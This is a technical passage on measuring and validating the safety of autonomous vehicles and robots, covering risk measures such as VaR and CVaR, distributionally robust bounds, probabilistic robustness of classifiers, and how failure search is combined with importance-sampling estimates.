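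The value at risk is still 0.01 in the last row, and would stay there if mode B injured 10,000 people instead of 100. As *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) explains, value at risk limits how often bad outcomes happen but not how bad they are. A limit on the failure probability has the same weakness, because requiring P₀(Z > z) ≤ a is equivalent to requiring VaRₐ ≤ z.

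CVaR takes more test runs to measure than VaR. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses statistical bounds that, at 95% confidence, require about 3/a runs for VaR and 1.5/a² for CVaR, where a is the fraction of worst cases being measured. For the worst 1 in 10,000 encounters, VaR needs 30,000 runs, as in the 3/n rule, and CVaR needs 150 million. Testers also need to know the greatest harm a run can cause, because otherwise a single unseen disaster could raise the average by any amount. If they calculate CVaR from a model's predictions, the result includes the model's errors. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore calibrates such predictions against what other road users actually did.

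### CVaR as a worst average

CVaR also answers a question about errors in P₀. Suppose a tester suspects that some scenarios are more common on the road than in P₀, but by a factor of no more than 1/a. How high could the average harm be? The answer comes from finding the distribution Q, with density q, that

maximises the average of Z under Q, subject to q(x) ≤ p₀(x)/a for every scenario x.

Moving probability from a milder scenario to a worse one always raises the average. To maximize it, the tester therefore raises the density of the worst scenario to the limit, then the next worst, and so on until the total probability reaches 1. At that limit, scenarios with total probability a under P₀ have total probability a × 1/a = 1 under Q, so the process stops after the worst share a, and every milder scenario gets zero probability. The average harm under this Q is the average over the worst share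 a of encounters, which is CVaRₐ.

If a = 1, Q cannot give any scenario a higher density than P₀ does. Both distributions must total 1, so Q equals P₀ and the result is the ordinary average. As a approaches 0, the limit on Q's density disappears, and Q can put all its probability on the worst scenarios that P₀ contains.

For a yes-or-no failure with probability p, the result is p/a, capped at 1. If no scenario is more than ten times as common on the road as in P₀, a failure probability of 1 in a million can rise to at most 10 in a million.

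### The highest failure probability near P₀

A limit on how much each density may rise is only one way to describe how far the road might differ from P₀. In *distributionally robust evaluation*, the tester chooses an *ambiguity set* U, which contains the distributions that might be the true one, and calculates the highest failure probability among them:

max over Q in U of Q( f(X) ≤ γ ).

Sinha and colleagues treat P₀ as known in their experiments, but they suggest using this kind of evaluation when conditions change, as with the random starting speed that made a formally verified network fail.

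A common choice of U contains every Q whose *chi-square divergence* from P₀ is at most r, the set's *radius*. This divergence is the average under P₀ of (q(x)/p₀(x) − 1)². With r = 0.01, the frequencies in P₀ are typically off by no more than 10%, since 0.1² = 0.01.

To raise the failure probability from p to u while adding as little divergence as possible, multiply the density of every failing scenario by u/p and that of every safe one by (1 − u)/(1 − p). The divergence is then

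p(u/p − 1)² + (1 − p)((1 − u)/(1 − p) − 1)² = (u − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to r gives the highest failure probability in the set, as long as it is no greater than 1:

u = p + √(r p(1 − p)).

The square root of p(1 − p) is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome, so this formula is the average plus √r standard deviations. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives the same formula with a radius ρ equal to r/2, so testers should check the definition before using a radius from another paper.

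If p is 1 in a million and r is 0.01, then u is about 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold increase. A typical error of 10% allows such a large increase because failing scenarios make up only a millionth of the traffic. Making them 101 times as common adds 100² × 0.000001 = 0.01 to the average squared error, which is the most the radius allows.

### How the choice of set changes the answer

Other definitions of distance give very different answers. The table shows the highest failure probability for a system that fails once in a million encounters under P₀. Here, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p₀(x)) under Q, and total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P₀ give to the same event.

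| Ambiguity set | Highest failure probability, per million |
|---|---|
| No scenario more than twice as common as in P₀ | 2 |
| Chi-square divergence at most 0.01 | 101 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence at most 0.01 | About 1,570 |
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 10,001 |

The three radii of 0.01 are on different scales, so a tester can't treat them as equally cautious. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never greater than the chi-square divergence, so its set contains every distribution in the chi-square set of the same radius, plus others. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) proposes judging walking programs for humanoid robots by their best and worst performance over distributions near the simulated one, and uses this inequality to simplify the calculations.

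A convenient formula can also make the bound for a set much looser than necessary. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) uses a general bound for Kullback–Leibler sets, which is the average plus the square root of half the radius. For the system in the table, this gives about 7%, which is about 45 times the exact figure.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that chi-square and Kullback–Leibler sets leave out every distribution that gives any probability to scenarios that have zero probability under P₀. These sets therefore allow for misjudged frequencies but not for omitted events. *Wasserstein distances* can allow for both, because they measure how far scenarios have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the simplest version, each scenario may move by up to β, so the highest failure probability is the probability,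 under P₀, of a scenario within β of a failure. In the earlier example of a system that fails at 4.5 standard deviations or more, a β of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 4 and raises the failure probability from 3.4 to 32 in a million.

Increasing the radius of a Wasserstein set also moves the measure from the average to the worst case. At a radius of zero, the set contains only the original distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a radius as large as the greatest distance between any two scenarios gives the pure worst case. But to define that distance, the tester has to decide how many metres of gap count as much as one metre per second of speed, and the result depends on that choice.

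### When the bound is too loose

These bounds can be too loose to support a decision. Suppose a regulator allows one failure in a million encounters, and the tester uses a chi-square set with r = 0.01. A car passes only if its failure probability under P₀ is below about 1 in 10 billion. Showing this takes 30 billion random tests without a failure, by the 3/n rule, so in practice the regulator would have to reject every car, even the safe ones.

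The best reply is to include in the set only errors that the tester has reason to suspect. The earlier table of motorway encounters gave 390 failures per billion, with pedestrians making up 0.01% of encounters. A chi-square set of radius r = 0.01 around the whole distribution raises this to about 62,800, because it includes distributions in which only the failing scenarios within each kind of encounter become more common. If the tester instead trusts the failure probability within each kind and doubts only how often each kind occurs, the same radius gives at most 1,390 per billion, reached when pedestrians are about 11 times as common as expected.

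Data can justify a smaller radius. With three kinds of encounter and n independent recorded encounters, a standard 95% confidence region for the exposures has a chi-square radius of about 6/n. A sample of 100,000 encounters, including about ten with pedestrians, gives a radius of 0.00006 and a total of at most about 470 per billion. The formula gives r = 0.01 for 600 encounters, but it does not hold if the sample includes no pedestrians, and a sample of that size has a 94% chance of including none. The set is also justified only for the traffic in which the encounters were recorded.

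Justifying a radius is harder for continuous quantities, such as gaps and speeds. Recorded data give no probability to values between the recorded ones, so a Kullback–Leibler set centred on the data cannot contain a continuous true distribution. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that Wasserstein sets can be confidence regions if the tester calibrates the radius. This takes far more data as the number of quantities grows. For extreme values, the type of distance matters too. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, compare several distances and give examples in which standard extreme-value methods greatly underestimate the extremes.

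If the data can't settle the radius, the tester can report how large a change the system can withstand. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) defines *stability* as the smallest change in the environment that pushes performance past an acceptable limit. If the limit is 1,000 failures per billion and only the exposures can change, the motorway car exceeds it at a chi-square radius of 0.0037, when pedestrians become seven times as common. A car with the same total of 390 that was equally likely to fail in every kind of encounter would never exceed it. Someone still has to judge whether pedestrians could become that common, but traffic engineers can answer that more easily than a question about divergences.

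### Which measure should a robot use?

Majumdar and Pavone try to narrow the choice by setting out rules that any sensible measure should obey. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk, and they propose six axioms for it:

- *Monotonicity*: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
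- *Translation invariance*: adding a certain cost c raises the deposit by c.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- *Subadditivity*: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
- *Comonotone additivity*: if the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
- *Law invariance*: two robots with the same probability distribution of costs need the same deposit.

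The average, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six conditions. Adding the variance to the average, a popular measure in robotics, breaks four of them, including monotonicity. For example, a controller whose cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability scores 3.75. One whose cost is 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations scores 3.44, so it counts as less risky even though its cost is never lower.

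Value at risk violates only subadditivity. Suppose each of two cars independently has a 0.8% chance of a crash that costs a million dollars. At a = 1%, neither car needs a deposit. Together they have about a 1.6% chance of at least one crash, so the joint deposit is a million dollars. A fleet can therefore exceed a risk limit that each of its cars meets.

Any measure that satisfies the first four axioms, called a *coherent* risk measure, equals the highest average cost over some set of distributions (an ambiguity set). Any measure that satisfies all six is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different values of a. Banking regulators moved from VaR to CVaR for market risk, and roboticists have since adopted such measures. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) surveys their use in planning, control and verification.

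A critic can reject several of the argument's premises. It expresses all costs in money, so it requires a price for a death. Positive homogeneity makes a crash that injures 100 people 100 times as bad as one that injures one, but many people think a disaster is worse than the same harm spread over many small accidents. They can use the wider class of *convex* risk measures, which satisfy only some of the axioms. Under law invariance, it doesn't matter who gets hurt, so a risk to pedestrians counts the same as an equal risk to passengers who chose to ride.

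Majumdar and Pavone have doubts about subadditivity and comonotone additivity. Both properties concern spreading risk across separate tasks, which makes little sense for a humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target at the same time.

Majumdar and Pavone also show that CVaR can give conflicting answers as information arrives. Suppose an operator accepts a trip if the average cost in the worst two-thirds of cases is zero or less. In dry weather the trip costs nothing. In wet weather it either costs 20 or earns 20, and earning is twice as likely, so the worst two-thirds of cases average zero. The operator would therefore accept the trip in either weather. But if wet and dry are equally likely and the operator has to decide before knowing the weather, the worst two-thirds average 5, and the operator refuses. Majumdar and Pavone propose applying the measure one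 step at a time, which removes the conflict but makes the result harder to interpret. The conflict matters more for a robot that keeps revising its plans than for a tester who scores completed runs.

### Robust to most changes

Researchers have applied the same ideas to image recognition, where the worst case is an adversarial example. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) proposed estimating the probability that a small random change to an image causes an error, instead of asking only whether any change does. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turned this into a training method. They call a classifier *probabilistically robust* on an image, with tolerance ρ, if it gives the right answer for at least a share 1 − ρ of random small changes. This amounts to a limit on the value at risk. Because VaR is hard to minimise,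 they train on CVaR, which is never lower. (They number its levels in the opposite direction, so their 0.95 is a = 0.05 here.)

Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their classifier labeled 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly and withstood 99% of random changes on 88.6% of images. The best rival reached 82.9% on that second measure. It used *adversarial training*, in which the classifier learns from images altered to fool it. But when they searched for the worst change to each image, their own classifier was right on only 0.7% of images, compared with 50% for the rival, so nearly every image had an error close to it.

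In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models and found instead that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for one type of network. The last column is the first multiplied by the third.

| Training | Right on unaltered images | Right under the strongest attack | Robust to 99% of changes, among images first classified correctly | Same, among all images |
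|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| With CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the papers count different images. Zhang and colleagues count only images that the classifier got right before any change, and describe the 2022 code's use of other images as a possible inconsistency. Converting Robey and colleagues' own figures in the same way gives about 94% for their method and 98% for a standard form of adversarial training, so those results also favour adversarial training. When all images are counted, however, training with random noise does best. The figure for all images is more useful for judging residual risk, because a car that misreads an unaltered stop sign has also failed. CVaR training does worse than ordinary training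 on this measure, so the 2022 method's advantage may not hold in other set-ups.

### A safety filter for a racing car and a fighter jet

Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use an ambiguity set to control a vehicle while it is moving. Their *safety filter* lets a fast controller drive for as long as possible before a cautious backup takes over. At each moment it goes through four steps:

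1. Consider a range of times for the handover, 50 in the main experiments, and simulate 1,000 possible futures for each.
2. Count a future as a failure if its safety margin falls to Lβ or below, instead of below zero. Here β is the radius of a Wasserstein set, and L is the most that the margin can change when the disturbances move by one unit.
3. Convert the count into an upper bound on the failure probability.
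4. Choose the latest handover time whose bound is within the permitted risk.

The second step extends the bound to every distribution in the ambiguity set. If a future fails under another distribution in the set, it lies within β of a simulated kind of future, and the margin of that simulated kind can be at most Lβ.

In simulation, a vehicle that could not stop had to steer around two obstacles from 25 random starting points. It stayed safe in 96% of runs with the filter and in 4% to 28% with four other methods. However, for two of those methods the researchers also counted a failure to find any solution as unsafe. A simulated racing car completed 92% of 50 half-laps safely with the filter and 76% without it, while its average speed fell only from 52.5 to 51.6 metres per second. For an F-16 flying low through a canyon, the share of safe flights rose from 40% to 88%.

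The formal guarantee requires a verified backup controller, which the racing car and the F-16 did not have. It also assumes that the radius is known. In the obstacle test, the researchers knew the size of the mismatch because they had created it themselves. Elsewhere, β has to be tuned. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 increased safe runs from 23 to 24 out of 25, but it also increased the average time to reach the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds.

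When Cherenson and colleagues lowered the permitted risk to 1%, the vehicle used its backup controller the whole time and never reached the goal. The number of simulations is enough to explain this result, although it looks like the excessive caution that critics expect from robust methods. The filter reserved half of the 1% for failures of the backup, which left about 0.50%. With 50 handover times to check at 99% overall confidence, even 1,000 simulations with no counted failures give a bound of 0.85%, so no handover time could have passed, however safe it was and however small the ambiguity set. A handover time could have passed with about 1,700 simulations and no counted failures.

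## Combining search and estimation in one test programme

A search can find failures that nobody suspected, but it can't measure how often they happen. Importance sampling can measure that, but only for failures that its proposal distribution covers. The natural remedy is to build the proposal from what the search finds. A test programme can do this in seven steps:

1. Search widely, with several methods and from many starting points, and keep every failure.
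2. Group the failures into modes, each with its own cause.
3. Build a proposal with one part for each mode, and draw a share of the runs from P₀ itself.
4. Draw new scenarios from this proposal, run them, and average the weights of the failures to estimate the failure probability, both in total and for each mode.
5. Multiply each mode's probability by the harm it causes, and rank the modes by the result.
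6. Repair the modes at the top of the list.
7. Search again, and estimate again on scenarios that nobody used for the repair.

Testers may be tempted to skip the fourth step, because the search has already produced something that looks like a failure rate.

### Why search results need weights

Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, tested a standard driver model in simulation by adding errors to what the car perceived. In a scenario that involves stopping on a highway, 2.16% of randomly sampled runs ended in a collision, compared with 8.6% of runs using Monte Carlo tree search and 98% to 100% when a trained attacker guided the tree search. The driver model was the same throughout, so the increase came only from better search.

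Moss and colleagues call this figure a biased failure probability, but they include it in an overall risk score, with ten times the weight of the average or worst impact speed. A car's score therefore depends partly on how well the search works against it. Their CVaR has a similar problem, because it describes the worst of the collisions the search collected, not the worst encounters on the road.

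Testers usually can't correct search results by weighting them afterwards. The weight p₀(x)/q(x) requires q, the density with which the method produces scenario x. A tree search or an evolutionary algorithm chooses each run based on earlier ones, so testers can rarely calculate its q. The fourth step avoids this by drawing a new sample from a distribution with a known density.

Weighting failures by probability can reverse the order in which engineers should fix them. The table shows invented results for a search that found 1,000 failures in a car.

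| Mode | Failures found by the search | Failures per billion encounters | Serious injuries per failure | Serious injuries per billion encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late for a cut-in | 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Overlooks a parked car at dusk | 150 | 300 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van | 50 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |

Most of the failures the search found were cut-ins, perhaps because they are easy to reach in small steps, but cut-ins cause less than 2% of the serious injuries. For each failure mode, the tester calculates the value in the last column by adding up weight times harm, w(x)·h(x), over the runs that failed in that mode and dividing by the total number of runs.

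Ranking modes takes fewer runs than measuring them precisely. With a proposal as efficient as the bell curve in the earlier worked example, about 80 runs per mode give a standard error of 25%. That is enough to rank the pedestrians (80 ± 20) above the parked cars (30 ± 8) with reasonable confidence. Reducing the standard error to 10% takes about 510 runs per mode.

### A proposal that covers every known mode

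In that earlier example, a system fails if a quantity X is at least 4.5 standard deviations above or below its average, and a proposal centred on 4.5 alone missed half of the failure probability. Suppose a search now turns up a failure on the lower side. The tester can switch to the mixture

q(x) = ½ q₊(x) + ½ q₋(x),

where q₊ and q₋ are bell curves centred on 4.5 and −4.5. Half of the runs fail, and a failure right at 4.5 has a weight of 0.00008, twice its previous weight because half as many runs now go to that side. About 510 runs give the right answer of 6.8 in a million with a 10% error.

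This is why the tester has to group the failures before building the proposal. Treating the two regions as one mode and fitting a single bell curve to both gives a curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 4.7. Two-thirds of the runs drawn from it land among the safe scenarios in the middle, and reaching a 10% error takes about 2,200 runs. Splitting one mode into two by mistake does much less damage.

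Drawing some runs from P₀ gives limited protection against modes that the search missed. Suppose the search missed the lower region, and the tester draws 90% of the runs from q₊ and 10% from P₀. As in Dietrich and colleagues' method, the share from P₀ limits every weight, here to 10. The number of runs needed for a true error of 10% then falls from 7 × 10²⁰ to 74 million, though plain sampling would need only 15 million. If the tester instead knows both regions and gives 45% of the runs to each, drawing the other 10% from P₀ raises the number of runs needed only from 510 to about 580.

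But limiting the weights doesn't ensure that the sample includes the overlooked region. Of 580 runs, 58 come from P₀, and the chance that any of them lands in that region is about 1 in 5,000. If one does, it adds 10/580, or 1.7%, to the estimate. That is 2,500 times the true failure probability, so the tester would almost certainly notice. Otherwise, the estimate is still half the true value and still looks precise. The tester would need 8.8 million runs for a 95% chance of hitting the overlooked region.

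The runs from P₀ also give an upper bound on the combined probability of all overlooked modes. If 0.1N of the N runs come from P₀ and none of these reveals a new mode, the 3/n rule gives a bound of 30/N. This is about 5% for 580 runs and 3 in 100,000 for a million.

### Learning where the failures are

When failures are very rare and the test reports only pass or fail, even the first failure can be hard to find. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, faced this problem when testing programs trained by reinforcement learning. Earlier versions of each program had failed much more often, so the researchers used the existing records of those failures to train a neural network, the *failure predictor*, to estimate the probability g(x) that a program fails from starting conditions x.

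To search for failures, they drew many starting conditions from P₀, ran only the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the program failed. To estimate the failure probability, they used importance sampling with a proposal proportional to

p₀(x) · √g(x).

The formula has a square root because the same starting conditions can lead to a failure in one run and not in the next. Starting conditions that always cause a failure give a more predictable result per run than those that cause a failure 1% of the time, so the best proposal favours them by a factor of 10 rather than 100. If every scenario either always fails or never does, the formula reduces to the ideal proposal described earlier.

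One program controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from a random starting pose. Another drove a simulated racing car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure.

| Runs needed | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, with predictor | Car, random | Car, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median of five programs) | 110,000 | 33 | 1,000 | 5 |
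| To estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | 510,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 750 |

For the humanoid, the predictor cut the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but the testing needed to estimate the failure probability by a factor of only 34. Estimation gained less because it needs every important type of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first failure of any type. Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid programs. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. Using the predictor, they chose a program more than three times as reliable as the one they chose using random testing.

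The researchers checked their estimates against 5 million random runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, which is good evidence that the predictor had not missed any large group of failures. The predictor might do worse on a system that engineers have just repaired, because the method relies on weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final one, and a repair can introduce a fault that no earlier version had.

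### Training the surrounding traffic

The failure predictor chooses only how a run begins. In traffic, danger can arise at any moment, so testers also want to influence other drivers during the run. But every change affects the run's weight, which is the product, over all its steps, of the natural probability of each driver's action divided by its probability under the proposal. Everything else cancels, as Delecki and colleagues show for disturbances in general. If the ratio is about 10% too high or too low at each of 300 steps, the product is typically off by a factor of 5.6, and the estimate becomes very noisy. If testers alter only three steps, the product is typically off by 19%.

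It is therefore better to intervene rarely. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues let the surrounding vehicles drive naturally most of the time and trained them to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one to make. This greatly reduced the test miles needed and kept the estimate unbiased.

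Training such drivers is hard because almost every moment in traffic is uneventful and teaches them nothing about crashes. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) removed the uneventful moments from the training data in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, explains that the training drops long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected but keeps moments such as another driver running a red light.

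Henry Liu, the project's senior researcher, reports in a poster that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. At those rates, a test that needs 275 million miles of natural traffic would need 2,750 to 275,000 miles. The team also used the method on test tracks, where a real car running Autoware reacted to simulated traffic.

This speed-up applies to measuring the crash rate in the modelled traffic, so it does not correct errors in the model of natural driving. It may also be smaller for unexpected failures. If a crash begins in a situation that the method classes as uneventful, the other drivers are still behaving naturally, so the crash occurs about as often as in plain sampling. The estimate can still include it, but only after many more runs.

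### Modelling the boundary between safe and failing scenarios

If each run is slow, a statistical model can stand in for most of them. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a model that predicts, for every untried scenario, how likely the system is to fail and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round they run three new scenarios and update the model:

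- one where the model is most uncertain
- one on the predicted boundary between safe and failing scenarios
- one drawn from the predicted failures, in proportion to P₀.

The choice of the first two favours scenarios that are common under P₀, though this preference fades as testing goes on. The final estimate of the failure probability is the share of P₀ that the model classes as failing.

Moss and colleagues applied this to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an aircraft's approach. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs (57%) because the method is designed to concentrate on failures. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, so plain sampling would have produced about six failures in the same number of runs.

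They also tested each way of choosing scenarios on its own, using an artificial problem with two failure regions and a known answer. Each version had 90 runs, and the results are averages over five repetitions.

| Scenarios chosen | Runs that failed | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model is most uncertain | 4% | 4.4% |
| On the predicted boundary | 41% | 94% |
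| From the predicted failures | 71% | 22% |
| A third of the runs each way | 30% | 3.6% |

Sampling the predicted failures found the most failures, but its estimate was six times less accurate than the even split's. A search that chooses only boundary scenarios can stay at the edge of one region and miss the other. Exploring the uncertain scenarios was almost as accurate as the even split, but it gave engineers far fewer failures to study. With only five repetitions, the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

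The estimate depends on the accuracy of the model, which may class a whole failure region as safe if no run has landed in it. This risk grows with the number of quantities, and the runway test had only two. Moss and colleagues calculated the final estimate on a grid of 500 values of each, or 250,000 points. The same grid for ten quantities would have about 10²⁷ points.

### Counting the unknown as failure

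Arief and colleagues do the opposite and count every scenario as a failure until a run proves it safe. This assumes that making a failing scenario more extreme never makes it safe. In the example with failures on both sides, suppose the assumption holds on each side and runs at 4.4 and −4.4 were safe. Every scenario between them is then safe, and the rest have a total probability of 10.8 in a million. This is a valid upper bound on the failure probability, 59% above the true value.

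If the tester had never tried a value below the average, the whole lower half would count as failing, and the bound would be about 50%. An overlooked region makes this bound far too high, whereas it would make an ordinary importance-sampling estimate too low. Arief and Bai (2021) call this a "relaxed efficiency certificate" in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. The method accurately estimates a bound on the failure probability, but not the probability itself.

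The method works even with a flawed search. In the two-dimensional test described earlier, Arief and colleagues took their first 10,000 runs from the single-bell-curve version of the cross-entropy method, which had missed one of the two dominating points. They learned the enlarged failure set from these runs and drew another 20,000 scenarios to measure its probability. The bound was above the true value every time. This second stage is also fast, because it uses the learned set instead of another simulation to decide whether a scenario counts as a failure. For one car following another, they calculated that checking whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

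With many quantities, however, the bound becomes loose, because a safe run proves only that scenarios at least as mild in every respect are safe. A safe run with hard braking and light rain proves nothing about slightly gentler braking in slightly heavier rain. In his 2025 talk *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation Using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief named this as a limitation, along with the difficulty of guaranteeing that the enlarged set contains every failure. He recommends the method when an upper bound is enough, but not when the tester needs an accurate failure rate. A bound below the acceptable risk supports accepting the system, but a high bound may mean either that the system is dangerous or that the search has left too much unexplored.

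### When only a few real tests are possible

Hundreds of runs are affordable in a simulator but often not on a test track or with a real robot. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, combine a few tests of the real target with many tests of a cheaper stand-in, the *proxy*. A scenario that is dangerous for the proxy may be harmless for the target, and the reverse can happen too. They therefore estimate the target's risk near each candidate scenario as

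target average − β × (proxy average in the n paired samples − proxy average in k further samples).

The paired samples have scores for both systems. If the proxy's scores in them happen to be higher than usual, the target's scores probably are too, and the formula corrects for that. The factor β depends on how closely the two systems' scores correlate. With the best β, the correction reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ²k/(n + k), where ρ is the correlation. Even with unlimited proxy runs, the correction can remove at most 25% of the variance if the correlation is 0.5, and about 2% if it is 0.15.

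The experiments support this. In a test of motion planning for automated cars, the correlation among dangerous scenarios was about 0.15, and the proxy helped little. In a test of software that detects vehicles in street images, with synthetic copies of the images as the proxy, the correlation was about 0.5, and 24% of the chosen tests revealed a failure, compared with 17% without the proxy. The target scores in the formula are predictions from a model trained on the few real tests. The correction can reduce the noise in those predictions but can't remove the model's bias.

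Parashar and colleagues also favour scenarios that differ from those already tested. When they switched this preference off in the vehicle-detection test, the share of tests revealing a failure rose from 24% to 30%, but the failures were more alike, and the measure of their spread fell from 0.78 to 0.60. A combined programme benefits more from the varied set, because any failure mode that the search misses is left out of the proposal. In 30 tests on a real four-legged robot, their method found the most severe kind of failure in a fifth of the tests, while a rival method found none of these failures. This comparison used only two repetitions.

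Across the tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as the methods it was compared with. It belongs in the first step of the programme because it selects tests to reveal failures and doesn't estimate how often they happen.

### Dividing the budget

Researchers have split their runs between search and estimation in very different proportions. O'Kelly and colleagues used five-sixths of their 600,000 runs on the lidar-based system to learn a proposal, while Arief and colleagues used a third of their samples to learn the failure set in the two-dimensional test.

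With a good proposal, the estimate itself needs few runs. In the example with two failure regions, 5,000 runs give a standard error of 3.2%, and 100,000 runs reduce it to 0.7%. If the search has missed a mode as large as all the known ones together, both estimates are half the true value. Once the standard error is around 10%, it is therefore usually better to use further runs to look for missed modes.

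The tester can look for overlooked failure modes with more searching or with more runs from P₀, and the better choice depends on the acceptable risk. If 90,000 runs from P₀ reveal no new mode, the overlooked modes have a combined probability of at most 1 in 30,000. That bound could be enough if the acceptable risk is 1 in 1,000. If the acceptable risk is 1 in a million, the bound is too weak, and a search is more likely to find the remaining modes.

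Real proposals are often much less efficient than this example. With 100,000 runs from their learned proposal, O'Kelly and colleagues still had a standard error of 45% at the lowest threshold. Testers can estimate how many runs they need by making a few hundred trial runs and calculating v, the variance of the weighted scores divided by the square of their mean. A relative standard error of e requires about v/e² runs. This number is only a minimum, because a trial sample that misses a mode underestimates v.

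Some testers can run only one fixed set of scenarios for both search and estimation. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select such a set from recorded driving, choosing cases that together resemble real traffic and cover high-risk situations. If a set contains a higher proportion of risky cases than real traffic, testers need to know how much higher before they can calculate a failure rate from the results.

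### When search and estimation disagree

A search can find a new failure even when the weighted estimate is low, because the failure may be very rare or may belong to a mode that the estimate already includes. The tester can check whether the proposal covers the new failure by calculating the weight p₀(x)/q(x) it would have had. If this is similar to the weights of the known failures, the proposal already covers that scenario. In the example, a proposal centred on 4.5 gives its known failures weights of at most 0.00004, while a failure at −4.5 would have a weight above 15 trillion. A single such failure shows that the proposal has a gap, and the tester should then add a part for the new mode and draw a new sample.

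Comparing the number of failures is a much weaker check. If the true failure probability is 6.8 in a million and the estimate is 3.4 in a million, a million plain runs will produce about seven failures instead of the predicted 3.4. Even if the estimate were correct, seven or more failures would occur about 6% of the time, so the tester might well dismiss the difference. But about half of the seven would lie below −4.5, where the proposal has almost no density, and the tester would see the problem at once from their weights.

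Plain sampling can also produce fewer failures than the weighted estimate implies. If an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is correct, the probability of seeing no failures in 100,000 plain runs is only about 1 in 22,000, so such a result is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester should look at the largest weights first. One or two runs may account for most of the estimate, or the calculation of p₀ or q may contain a mistake.

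Uesato and colleagues suggest running both estimators side by side, with the same number of runs each. If plain sampling finds at least several failures, the tester uses its estimate. Otherwise, the tester uses the weighted estimate based on the predictor. This takes at most twice as many runs as plain sampling alone. The rule is sensible for moderately rare failures, but when plain sampling finds none, the tester has no independent check on the weighted estimate. It is then better to report both results, such as a weighted estimate of 3.4 in a million and an upper bound of 30 in a million from 100,000 plain runs without a failure.

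### Testing again after a repair

Suppose 100,000 random runs reveal ten failures. Engineers study all ten and change the software until it passes those scenarios, but the change fixes only half of all failing scenarios. Running the same 100,000 scenarios again could then produce no failures. The 3/n rule would seem to give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure probability, although the true value is 5 in 100,000. The rule doesn't apply because the engineers chose the repair to suit these scenarios. A new random sample of the same size would have a 99.3% chance of revealing at least one failure.

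Uesato and colleagues saw something similar when they retested their programs from starting conditions that had caused failures during training. One of the five humanoids no longer fell from any of these conditions, though it still fell from others. For the racing car, fewer than 20 of them could occur in the test distribution, and none caused a crash, even though random testing typically found a crash in about 1,000 runs.

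The tester can still use the old proposal after a repair, as long as they draw new scenarios from it. Suppose a repair moves both failure thresholds in the example from 4.5 to 5 standard deviations, which cuts the failure probability from 6.8 to 0.57 in a million. Using the mixture centred on 4.5 and −4.5, the tester can estimate the new probability to within 10% in about 700 runs. But that mixture was built for the old failures and may not cover a fault that the repair introduced, so the tester also has to search the repaired system again.

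## Simulation fidelity and the evidence regulators ask for

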